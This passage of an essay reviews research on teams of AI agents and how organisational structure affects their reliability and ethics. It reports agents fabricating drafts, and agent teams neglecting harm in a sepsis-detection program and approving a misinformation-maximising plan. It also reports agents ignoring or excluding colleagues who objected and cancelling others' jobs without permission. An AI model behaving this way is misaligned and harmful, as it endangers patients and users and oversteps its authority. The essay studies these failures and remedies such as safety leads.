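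Dochkina's result suggests that firms are shaped partly by how slowly people work. Sixteen agents taking turns need sixteen steps, whereas a coordinator can assign roles in one step and have everyone work at once in the next. Radner's managers faced the same delay when they combined figures. A firm would rarely ask sixteen people to wait for one another, because each might take a week. Agents take minutes, so they can more often work in sequence, with each reading everything that came before.

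### Is a context window like human attention?

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) argues that a limited context window constrains an agent much as limited attention constrains a person. Simon explained organisations as a response to such limits, so Waites concludes that engineers should make agents reliable through organisational structure as well as by training each one to behave well.

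Waites built a writing system on this principle. A Composer drafts a document, a Corroborator checks it against the sources, and a Critic judges the argument without seeing the sources. A human reviewer told not to look at the sources might do so anyway, but the Critic has no way to open them. Over 474 small tasks, the Corroborator classified as fabricated 52% of the drafts it checked, and completed documents took an average of 4.3 rounds. In one case, the system had to write a literature review from raw search records that couldn't support one. It made things up at first, but over five rounds it moved towards refusing and suggesting alternatives.

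Waites presents these as observations from a working system, not as a controlled experiment. They also support an argument for withholding information that, unlike the one about attention, would still apply if context windows were unlimited. The Critic had enough space to read the sources, but Waites kept them from it so that its judgement would be independent. Auditors are separate from accountants for a similar reason.

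*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) also draws lessons from organisations, but argues that an agent system "cannot simply adopt the structure" of the human one it imitates. Agents may drift out of their assigned roles during long conversations. Contracts don't motivate them, and their goals come from a user or provider rather than management. They can also do things employees can't, such as starting extra copies of themselves that share one long-term memory. Engineers therefore need to test and adapt principles from firms before relying on them.

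The two positions are partly compatible. Limited context and limited attention both force a system to choose what to read now, and make summaries valuable. But a person who can't finish a long report today can continue tomorrow and remember the gist, whereas an agent keeps only what fits in its context or what it wrote in a file. Unlike a manager's attention, a context window can also be enlarged. If Waites is right about why agents need organising, teams of agents should lose their advantage as windows grow, except where the work needs independent checks or has to happen in parallel.

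### When safety is nobody's job

A team can also behave worse than its members would alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on ten consulting jobs and two software projects in which the most profitable answer was harmful. Teams running Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than the same model working alone. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agent's.

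The agents in these runs behaved in ways familiar from large offices. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, did their work without objecting. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then left those colleagues off later emails. In one software project, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had written a more balanced method itself.

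Srinivasan and colleagues set out to find the cause, and the sepsis program was one of their tests. The agents had instructions to write a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 of those while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget.

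With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. But on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from the model's capability or from the team's record on another task.

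The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing cases. When they discovered this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Averaged over the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. Among runs that matched on whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference was 4 points.

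This is strong evidence for the sepsis task, though it is a statistical comparison based on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts. The same behaviour explained much less of the gap on the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either. Making one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked much better.

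| Change to the sepsis team | Average gain in cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) |
| Document setting out the safety requirements | 15.2 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points |

The safety lead got more agents to test and repair the program. The document hardly changed how often they did so, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious about its own part. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy on both software tasks. A similar combination, with an ethics lead, also worked best on consulting jobs with Opus 4.1. The study covered only Claude models.

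The mechanism may not be the same as in people. A human bystander may keep quiet from embarrassment or because someone else will get the blame. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, so a coding agent that leaves another agent's faulty file alone may simply be doing what it was assigned. That would explain why it helped to give one agent both the task of checking the whole and the authority to fix it, while a formal label of accountability made little difference in Chen's experiments.

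### When each person has their own agent

Srinivasan's agents shared a task, whereas those in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) served different people but drew on the same resource. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a night's computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent acting for everyone, called a coordinator, achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't.

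Agents in larger teams were less likely to take part. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents did something in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Agents running GPT and Qwen models instead interfered too much, cancelling or cutting back others' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher than others of the same kind. A good manager might also cancel a less valuable job, but nobody had given these agents the authority to do so.

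Adding a lead agent to the Claude teams helped at every size. When the lead had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people outperformed the coordinator. So dividing the work among agents doesn't necessarily produce worse results than using one agent.

In another setting, agents ordered a meal or booked a trip together, and one person had made a special request. The request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of runs, but the software had added it to that agent's context before the agent ordered in only 47% to 67% of them. In the rest, the request was like an unread email. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference. When the researchers blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed met the request, compared with 46% when rerun without this change. This failure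 fits Waites's comparison with attention well, because the team had the information but it was missing from the context of the agent placing the order.

More communication does not always help, however. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 agents that could use only shared patient notes and the calendar found places for 81% of urgent patients, compared with 70% for agents that could also send messages.

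Some failures occur because the agents are too alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity, and groups running five different models left some capacity unused after sharing the same evidence. In some tests, each agent also received a number. Groups did better when their members received different numbers than when all nine received the same one, although the overall mix of numbers was identical. Copies of one model that read the same thing tend to make the same choice. Firms automatically get some protection from this because no two employees are identical.

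### Organisation as a separate level

In the sepsis experiment, the single agent and the team used the same weights and had the same task, but the difference in arrangement changed the results by as much as 59 points. Nobody could have found this by studying the network alone, just as interviewing three directors separately would not reveal that their board will contradict itself. An organisation of networks has properties of its own, and some of its failures also occur in firms.

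This counts against describing a firm as one neural network, whose weights are all trained on a single loss. The nine copies in Srinivasan's team had been trained to be good assistants individually, and the experiment did not adjust them based on the team's performance. In this respect they were more like employees, who are educated separately before they join a firm, than like layers of a network. Engineers could test how much this matters by training a team on its joint result. If the gap between the team and a single agent disappeared, separate learning would be a large part of why organisations fail.

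The size of the gap still depends on which model the members use. Shen and colleagues found no clear gap in two GPT models, although one of them scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed on the consulting jobs and the sepsis task, but not on the news recommender.

The resemblance to human failures also calls for caution, because language models learn from text that people wrote, including a great deal about offices, managers and keeping to one's own job. An agent assigned the role of junior coder may hold back because the work has been divided, or because that is how junior coders behave in the text it learned from. To separate these explanations, researchers could run the same team twice, once with job titles and once with neutral labels such as "process 3", while keeping the tasks, permissions and messages the same. If the neutral team tests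 the whole program just as rarely, the division of work is probably the cause, but if it tests more often, the agents with job titles have been imitating human workers.
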